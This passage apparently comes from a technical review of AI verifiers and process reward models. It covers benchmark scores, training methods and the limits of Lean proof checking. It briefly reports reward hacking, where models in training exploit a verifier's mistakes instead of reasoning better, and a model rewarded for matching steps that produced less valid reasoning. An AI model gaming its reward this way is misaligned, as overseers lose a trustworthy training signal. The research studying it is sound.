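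The benefit also depends on the training data. When both versions were trained on PRM800K alone, the two-pass version beat the correctness-only version by just 0.3 points on ProcessBench and 0.6 on PRMBench. Adding the Mistral solutions raised the full model's ProcessBench score by 4.3 points, more than either design change. Adding four times as many Mistral solutions lowered the score slightly.

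On PRMBench, the merged version did better in all four categories that concern soundness.

| PRMBench category | Two error types | Merged error label | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical soundness | 73.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Step consistency | 68.7 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Domain consistency | 66.3 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| Confidence invariance (errors stated confidently) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Circular logic | 65.8 | 62.0 | 66.4 |
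| Redundancy | 52.1 | 51.7 | 57.9 |

A separate label for consistency errors did not improve the detection of inconsistent steps. The full model's small overall lead comes mostly from its results on circular logic, which neither error label was designed to cover. The first pass does seem to help, since both two-pass versions beat the correctness-only version by about four to eight points in every soundness category. So training a verifier to look for errors before scoring a step may well be useful, even if naming the type of error adds little.

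The gain in guided search is the weakest evidence. The published figure averages results over six test sets of very different sizes. The next table converts the percentages into numbers of problems solved, using the standard size of each set.

| Test set | Problems | Two error types | Merged error label | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 25 | 21 | 22 |
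| MATH | 500 | 394 | 402 | 408 |
| OlympiadBench | 200 | 73 | 71 | 74 |
| College MATH | 200 | 110 | 107 | 107 |
| Minerva MATH | 272 | 100 | 102 | 98 |
| All | 1,242 | 708 | 707 | 712 |

Nearly all of the full model's lead over the merged version comes from six problems in the two smallest sets. In the average, one AIME problem counts as much as 17 MATH problems. Across all 1,242 problems, the three versions solved nearly the same number, with the simplest slightly ahead.

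In the experiments on prompted verifiers, by contrast, describing the types of error raised scores considerably. This is probably because a trained model has already learned what to look for from hundreds of thousands of labelled steps, while a prompted model gets this information from the description.

### Four kinds of verifier under the same conditions

Lee and colleagues compared outcome and process models, each in a discriminative form, which outputs only scores, and a generative form, which writes a check before scoring. Within each experiment, all four models started from the same base model. The researchers trained them on PRM800K for mathematics. For the other experiments, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and physics. The main test was to choose the best of several chains for the same question.

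| Verifier | Output | Mathematics | 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | One score | Weakest | About equal to discriminative process |
| Discriminative process | A score per step; the lowest counts | Better than discriminative outcome | About equal to discriminative outcome |
| Generative outcome | A written check and one verdict | Best overall, by a small margin | Best |
| Generative process | A written check with a verdict per step | Close behind generative outcome | Weakest |

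The generative outcome model also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In medicine and law, both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. But the generative models are much slower. Checking one chain took 0.057 seconds with the generative outcome model and 0.0005 seconds with either discriminative model.

The generative outcome model is prompted to verify the solution "step by step", and its written check can examine every step, so its success is not evidence against checking steps. It differs from the generative process model in that it gives only one verdict, and Lee and colleagues matched only that verdict against a label when they selected its training examples.

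The move from mathematics to 14 subjects also changed the labelling. People labelled the steps in mathematics, while Llama 3.1 70B labelled them in the other subjects. For the outcome models, Lee and colleagues labelled a mathematics chain correct only if all its steps were correct, but in the 14 subjects they used the final answer. The process models' weaker results outside mathematics could come from the change in subject matter or from either change in labelling.

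All of these tests measured success by whether the verifier predicted or selected a correct final answer, so a verifier got credit for accepting a flawed chain that reached one. The study therefore supports using generative outcome models to choose answers, but it does not show which kind of verifier best recognises sound reasoning.

### Chains with a wrong step and a right answer

The choice of training target matters most for what Lee and colleagues call "aha" chains, in which a model makes a mistake and later recovers. In ProcessBench, they counted solutions with at least one wrong step and a right final answer as "aha" chains, and these make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Both kinds of process model did poorly on them, while outcome models did better. With a larger base model, the outcome models improved and the process models got worse.

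But every chain in this group has a right answer, so a program that accepts everything would get a perfect F1. If the target were soundness, the larger process models' lower scores might be an improvement. The definition also doesn't require the chain to correct its mistake, so the chain about the two monuments would qualify even though it never corrects the date.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the outcome models were only recognising right answers. They replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains and kept the final step. The outcome models' scores fell sharply, and more so for the larger models, so the models were using the reasoning to some extent. They might still miss a single faulty step, which is a much smaller change.

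To judge chains that really correct themselves, a verifier needs the steps that follow the mistake. *GPRM* (2026) gives the verifier these later steps along with the step being judged. The verifier checks whether the later steps make reasonable use of that step, whether the step helps answer the question, and whether it is itself correct. This is practical for a finished chain, but during a search another model has to complete the solution before GPRM can score a candidate step.

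### Does the error of step scores grow with length?

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer outcome models for long chains. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct, given that all earlier steps are, and let v_t be the verifier's estimate. The probability that the whole chain is correct is the product of the u_t, so its logarithm is a sum. If the verifier multiplies its estimates, its total error on the logarithmic scale is also a sum:

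D = Σ (log v_t − log u_t), for t = 1, …, T.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the random part of the error at each step. Its variance averages at least s² over the chain, errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of two closer errors is never below −c. The variance of the sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances. The variances add up to at least s²T. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, so the covariance term is at least −2kcT. The expected squared error is therefore at least

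(s² − 2kc)T,

which grows in proportion to the number of steps as long as s² is greater than 2kc. With independent errors and s² = 0.01, the typical error is at least a factor of 1.2 for 4 steps and 2.7 for 100. For a generative process model, random variation between its written checks increases this lower bound.

Lee and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of outcome models has an upper bound that does not depend on chain length. However, this follows directly from their assumption that the variance of the model's error does not grow with length, so the theorem leaves open whether judging a long chain all at once is as easy as judging a short one.

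The process theorem also matches the experiments only loosely. The theorem concerns the product of step scores, whereas the discriminative process model used the lowest step score. The theorem also assumes that a right final answer means every earlier step is correct, which excludes the "aha" chains. A large logarithmic error may not affect the verdict. For example, a verifier that estimates a probability of 0.001 when the true value is 0.00001 is off by a factor of 100 but still rejects the chain.

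In the experiments, the process models lost more accuracy than the outcome models as chains got longer. Across subjects, the generative process model's advantage over majority voting correlated at −0.61 with average chain length. The correlations for the other three models lay between −0.06 and 0.40, which could easily be chance with only 14 subjects. Long chains may also contain more mistakes that do not affect the final answer, so the process models could have correctly rejected some unsound chains that were counted as their errors.

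### Noisy labels and missing long chains

Wrong step labels may also explain the process models' poor results outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in PRM800K and retrained the models. The discriminative process model was very sensitive to the flipped labels, and the generative one was less sensitive. Random flips are a mild test, though, because a model that labels steps probably repeats the same kinds of mistakes, and a verifier can learn them.

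Consensus filtering caused a different problem for the generative process model by removing long chains from its training data more often than short ones. It keeps an example only if the written check matches the label of every step up to the first error, and longer chains have more labels to match. For the 14 subjects, filtering left 94,156 examples for the generative process model and 171,780 for the generative outcome model.

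The examples that survived filtering also differed in length from the test chains. Their lengths would have to shift by about 3.1 steps on average to match the test set, compared with 0.5 for the generative outcome model's examples. The process model did worst in the subjects where this mismatch was largest. Better labels and looser filtering kept more examples, but they barely reduced the mismatch and did not improve the results.

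### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

Lee and colleagues trained all their verifiers by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training favours the successful ones. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning in TIPS, a method that teaches a model to label steps without any step labels in its training data. The model writes out a check, labels every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It gets a reward of 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, whatever step labels it gave. Training compares several responses to the same solution and reinforces everything in those with above-average rewards.

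With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. It raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at greater length, from 60.3 to 85.2. Two earlier methods that also learn step scores from outcome labels used 197,000 solutions but reached 45.3 and 41.5 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The written check is essential. When Fan and colleagues had the model output only labels, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. They explain this with a lower bound on how much the check must reveal about the steps:

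information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R).

D is whether the solution is right, R is the model's internal state before it writes the check, and Y is the set of true step labels. H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before the check (1 bit), and the final verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the check must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, the bound falls to about 0.03 bits.

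Fan and colleagues consider the last term small in mathematics, but that is doubtful for hard problems. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step, so finding an error does not show whether the answer is correct. The bound also concerns the information in the written check, and the model could still label steps wrongly. The high scores are therefore better evidence for TIPS than the theory.

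The method's results vary by model and task. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's final verdicts kept improving, while its step labels first improved and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut for predicting wrong answers. On tool-use tasks, average accuracy in locating the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. On the HotpotQA part, which is closest to the fact-based questions in REVEAL, two models gained 0.8 points and one lost 3.2.

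Better error detection also barely improved answer selection. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score by 25 points, but its average accuracy when choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a related method, RL Tango, which trains a solver and a step-checking verifier together, using outcome rewards for both.

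### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor reference answers. For each possible position of the first error, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. They add up the log-probabilities that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to these signs. A high total means that position is plausible according to the model.

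One method scores several reasoning chains in one prompt, so the model can use the earlier chains as examples when judging each one. Reinforcement learning then trains a verifier to choose the error positions that get the highest joint score. The method needs to correct a flaw in this score, which can become very high when all the chains are given the same error position, whether or not it is right.

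The trained verifier beat the untrained model's own scoring on every part of ProcessBench, by 8.5 points on grade-school problems and about 13 on each of the two hardest sets. It still scored only 42.7 and 39.8 on those two sets, so it misses or misplaces many errors.

Gadetsky and colleagues also report that their verifier matches supervised ones at choosing among eight solutions. It was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a version trained on the human labels. But all ten verifiers scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguishes them. Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were only 0.2 points apart, yet Pala and colleagues report that they score 31.5 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. Equal results at choosing answers are therefore very weak evidence of equal skill at finding errors.

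The unsupervised verifier had a clearer advantage as a source of rewards for training other models. A model in training may learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes instead of reasoning better, which is known as reward hacking. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 rounds when the supervised verifier was the only reward, but finished normally with the unsupervised one. Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both verifiers. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

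*ScalePRM* (2025) also trains verifiers without reference answers. Its process models judge each step and give a final verdict on the solution, with or without a written explanation for each step.

A model can earn rewards for correct steps without connecting them into a sound chain. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a very small model earned rewards for intermediate calculations that matched a reference solution. It answered 63.7% of grade-school problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for right answers. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its chains were logically valid, compared with 40% for the other model, and its chains were much longer. The sample is small, and the rewards came from matching numbers rather than from a trained verifier.

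### Trained verifiers that use tools

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, train a verifier to plan its own checks and run Python code for calculations. It examines each solution twice. A forward check starts from the question and tests whether each step follows from the ones before. A backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it meets all the conditions in the question, which can reveal an omission that a forward check would miss. Training began with 15,000 example checks, followed by reinforcement learning on 50,000 more cases, with a reward based only on the verifier's final verdict.

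The paper emphasises a 25.2-point lead over an existing outcome model at choosing among 128 solutions to MATH problems. A comparison that uses the same base model, Qwen3-4B, is more informative.

| Test set | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Trained verifier with tools |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 51.9% | 57.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 53.3% |

The gain on AIME is five problems out of 30. The trained verifier also used about 8,300 tokens per solution, compared with 2,600 for the prompted model, and took 2.7 times as long. Either check alone did nearly as well as both together, with half the computation. The combination checks each solution twice, so its small advantage may come from the second check rather than from the change of direction. Comparing it with two forward checks would distinguish between these explanations.

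## How much room for improvement is left

How much room verifiers have to improve, often called headroom, depends on the standard used. Verifiers can be compared with a perfect benchmark score or with experts, who do not always agree with one another. Headroom can also be measured by how many errors still do harm when people use the verifier.

A verifier that raises many false alarms can still be useful. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined several language models into one verifier and ran it on 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. The model that wrote the solutions then retried the flagged problems with the verifier's diagnoses, which raised its share of right answers from 80.0% to 88.5%. Some of the gain probably came from simply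 trying again. Only 18 right answers became wrong, so the false alarms did little damage, but they would matter much more if a person had to investigate each one.

### When 100% is the wrong target

REVEAL's annotators agreed only moderately about logic (an alpha of 0.46), so some of its labels are probably wrong. If a fifth of the steps were really incorrect and each annotator independently mislabelled 12% of steps, alpha would be roughly the published value. A majority of five annotators would then be wrong about only 1.4% of steps. But most of those mistakes would be on correct steps, which are four times as common, so about one in 18 of the steps labelled "incorrect" would really be correct. A perfect verifier would accept these steps, and the benchmark would count each one as a missed error.

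Annotators can disagree because they apply different standards. For example, they may differ over whether a passage about an animal's prey shows that the animal is a predator, and no verdict on that step is right under both standards. A direct way to estimate the highest score a verifier can be expected to reach is to have another expert label the steps, then score those labels as if a verifier had produced them.

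Dropping disputed chains makes a benchmark easier, and REVEAL drops 18% of its chains because they are disputed. If a verifier judges 90% of the remaining chains correctly but only half of the disputed ones, its accuracy on all the chains is 83%. Barkallah and colleagues also dropped disputed cases from their benchmark of AI-written research proofs. They began with 39 proofs, set aside those from one system that made many errors, and kept only the 16 on which all the referees agreed.

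For *AdvancedMathBench*, by contrast, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for proofs on which a verifier gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated checks. Scores on this benchmark are therefore probably lower than they would be on a random sample of proofs.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

ProcessBench tests verifiers on finding the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions, using mistakes that models made naturally. Its overall score is the unweighted average of the balanced F1 scores on four problem sets, GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Pandit and colleagues estimate that only 10.3% of the problems are open-ended, so knowing the final answer can often help a verifier.

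Song and colleagues released PRMBench in 2025, with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had a language model inject errors into them, which let them measure each kind of error separately. The 14-billion-parameter version of *GPRM* scores 82.6 on errors stated with confidence, but 65.9 on missing prerequisites and 64.8 on circular logic. Most verifiers score above 97 on another category, which contains different correct solutions to the same problem, because a verifier can score well there by accepting everything.

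### Scores on ProcessBench since 2024

The dates in the table are those of publication.

| Verifier | Date | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | December 2024 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | January 2025 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | October 2025 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
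| FARE-20B | October 2025 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 84.6 |
| GPRM, 14B | November 2026 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

The October 2025 figures come from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used its own prompt. That prompt may be why GPT-5 scored lower than the much older o1-mini. Strong models may also have reached the point where many of the remaining disagreements are about the exact location of an error.

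*OPV* (2025) provides evidence for this second explanation. It scored gpt-oss-120b's verdicts on ProcessBench both strictly, requiring the model to name the same faulty step as the annotators, and loosely, counting only the verdict on the whole solution. On the OlympiadBench solutions, its figures imply that the model recognised more than 99% of the faulty solutions as faulty but named the annotators' step in only about 80%. The model also rejected about 14% of the correct solutions. Its accuracy on the loose score was about 98% on GSM8K and between 96% and 97% on MATH, so these two sets are nearly solved. The two olympiad-level sets still leave some room for improvement, mainly in locating errors and accepting correct solutions.

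The test set-up can affect scores more than the model does. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 located the first error in only 7.4% of faulty MATH solutions, for a balanced F1 of 13.6. Xu and colleagues measured a balanced F1 of 89.5. The model's ability cannot explain a gap this large. The cause is unknown, but it could be that the prompt and the labels number the steps differently.

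Recent papers on trained verifiers give little information about the current frontier because they still compare their results with models from 2024. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip et al., 2026) uses ideas from game theory to divide the credit for a right answer among the steps, so its verifier needs no step labels. The verifier's ProcessBench average is 1.9 points below GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and o1-mini are the strongest closed models in both *SPRM*'s comparison and *GPRM*'s ProcessBench table.

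### Scores on harder benchmarks

| Benchmark and task | Leading verifier | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, every step | GPT-5 | 85.8 | October 2025 |
| Hard2Verify, first error | GPT-5 | 75.7 | October 2025 |
| AdvancedMathBench, verdict only | GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | July 2026 |
| AdvancedMathBench, verdict and reasons | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.1 | July 2026 |
| PRMBench | GPRM, 14B | 74.6 | November 2026 |
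| VisualProcessBench | BayesianPRM | 62.2 | October 2026 |
| DeltaBench | Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 61.5 | August 2026 |

The PRMBench and VisualProcessBench scores use measures other than balanced F1. All the general models in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best verifiers of late 2026 may well do better.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 85.8 for step labels in October 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the same prompt in August 2026. The margin of error is about three points, so these scores show no sign of progress. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and other models with their own, more elaborate prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5, and GLM-5.2, the best single open-weight model, 69.4.

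Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 with the original prompt, but these figures come from a new prompt, so they do not show that Gemini has got worse since then. Under the new prompt, the verifier must report only specific, well-supported defects, which probably makes some models miss more errors. The change also seems to have lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by at least five points.

Combining the objections of several verifiers closes much of the gap between open-weight models and GPT-5.4. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b that checked each solution separately and then debated their findings scored 82.3, at about a sixth of the cost of a single check by Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping every objection without a debate gave most of the benefit. Majority voting did much worse because the copies seldom flagged exactly the same steps.

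Adding four other models to GPT-5.4 raised its score only from 83.9 to 84.4. The remaining errors may be ones that all the models miss. But some may come from Hard2Verify's rule that a step is wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, since a verifier can reasonably mark such a step valid.

The first-error score is a better guide than the step-label score to how much room for improvement is left. Step labels are easier in one respect, because a verifier that has found one mistake can label many later steps correctly just by following that mistake's consequences. GPT-5's best first-error score was 75.7, and it scored 69.7 when the prompt asked for the first error directly.

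For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues had mathematicians with doctoral-level training judge 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. The mathematicians separated fatal errors from minor ones that an author could easily repair. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but it rejected only 55.1% of the invalid proofs for reasons that matched the mathematicians' analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

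GPT-5.5 made two kinds of mistake, which need different fixes. It wrongly rejected 95 proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict about something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Two thirds of these had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, and 22% had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument.

Training on expert annotations can close some of this gap. On 94 held-out proofs, a 35-billion-parameter verifier trained this way scored 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Checking each proof eight times and rejecting it if any check failed raised the trained verifier's score to 82.1. The sample is small, and the verifier may mostly have learned how much detail these experts expect. Even so, the part of the gap that training closed cannot be due to random noise in the labels.

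**Long chains and images.** DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning about science, code and general questions, in which people marked the steps with errors. Wang and colleagues report a best score of 61.5, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing. VisualProcessBench covers problems with images and has 26,950 human step labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a best score of 62.2 on it, but compares only trained reward models.

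*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark in mathematics and engineering, supports a more optimistic view. It concludes that strong general models can already distinguish valid reasoning from lucky guesses well enough to provide useful training rewards. This is compatible with low scores elsewhere, because training can benefit from a reward that is right more often than not, while a person relying on a particular proof needs a much more reliable check.

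### Why better models reopen the gap

Verifiers that did well on ProcessBench often did badly on Hard2Verify, even though both benchmarks ask for the first error.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |

These scores all date from 2025 or earlier. Part of the drop comes from harder problems, stricter labels and a much larger share of open-ended questions (78.5%). But the solutions also came from stronger models, which tend to make subtler mistakes. Pandit and colleagues compared three verifiers on solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's mistakes were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch. Claude was also the weakest solver, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. The labelling rule may exaggerate the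 difference, because one obvious early mistake makes many later steps count as wrong.

Pandit and colleagues also find that models usually label a larger share of steps correctly than they write correctly, and take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a verifier that accepted every step would already match the share written correctly, so a verifier with any skill would exceed it.

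Kong and colleagues found that, among 11 models, those better at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (a correlation of 0.78). Proof-writing ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with balanced F1, because some strong models were also too strict with valid proofs. Avoiding an error is a different skill from noticing one, since GPT-5.5 rarely made structural errors in its own proofs but often missed them in others.

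Trained verifiers have another problem because they learn from the mistakes of particular models. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues (2026) showing that verifiers trained on one generation of models do poorly on answers from the next. Both the training data and the benchmarks therefore need updating as models improve.

### Natural and injected errors

Researchers can inject errors with little effort to get enough examples of rare faults, but injected errors may look different from natural ones. If someone changes a number and leaves the rest of the solution the same, the later steps will contradict the change, which makes the error easier to detect. When a model makes the mistake itself, it usually uses the wrong number in the later steps too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, on grade-school problems, GPT-4o was much better at labelling steps in solutions with injected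 errors than in those with natural ones.

The two types of benchmark can also rank verifiers differently. The 14-billion-parameter GPRM scores higher than o1-mini on PRMBench's injected errors (74.6 to 68.8) but lower on ProcessBench's natural errors (75.8 to 87.9). The first stage of GPRM's training used solutions with injected errors, so it may have learned to recognise the kind of mistake that PRMBench contains. A high PRMBench score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will catch the mistakes models make naturally.

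### Gaps outside mathematics

In multi-step question answering, verifiers still miss many faulty chains. Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check chains from three systems that search for documents as they reason. Of the chains it rejected, 80% to nearly 100% were faulty, but it missed 38% to 68% of the faulty ones. Checking only final answers would also have missed some faulty chains. Among Search-R1's chains with right answers, 20% had a faulty step on HotpotQA, 55% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 44% on MuSiQue, though the MuSiQue figure is based on only about 56 chains.

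Finding the first mistake in an AI agent's actions is also hard. *GPRM* reports results on a benchmark of agents that do simulated household tasks, shop online and answer research questions. GPT-4.1 named the step where the run first went wrong in 28% of cases, and GPRM did so in 54%.

The available figures for medicine and security come from tests with planted errors. PRO, the method that traces errors to their origin, missed or wrongly located most of the errors in medical reasoning, and VERA missed more than half of the unsupported assumptions in explanations of security bugs. Current frontier models would probably do better on both tests. The room for improvement in law is harder to estimate because Feng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both compared their verifiers' results with final answers instead of expert judgements of the reasoning.

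### What machine-checked proof removes

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. A language model therefore doesn't need to judge whether the inferences are valid, and the check is no less reliable for long proofs.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, notes that when a language model writes both the statements and the proofs, the kernel checks only the proofs. Checking the statement of a single theorem is usually manageable because it is much shorter than the proof, although the reader also has to check the definitions it uses. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove, such as an extra assumption or contradictory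 assumptions. If a model translated hundreds of everyday arguments into Lean, someone would have to compare hundreds of statements with the originals.

A correct proof can also establish too little. Substituting 2 for x confirms that 2 solves x² = 4, but doesn't show that −2 does too. A formal proof can establish that a list of solutions is complete, but only if the statement being proved requires all the solutions.

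Lean cannot check facts about the world either. In the running example, it would reject step 3, because 1886 is not earlier than 1879. But it would accept the false date in step 2 if someone entered it as an assumption. Yin argues that for open-ended factual questions, such as medical diagnosis, a verifier can at best compare claims with a trusted source and cannot guarantee that nothing is missing.

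Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries lack much of modern mathematics and that experts can take months or years to translate a research proof. Even when a proof is fully checked, the accompanying English explanation, which most readers will rely on, may be wrong.
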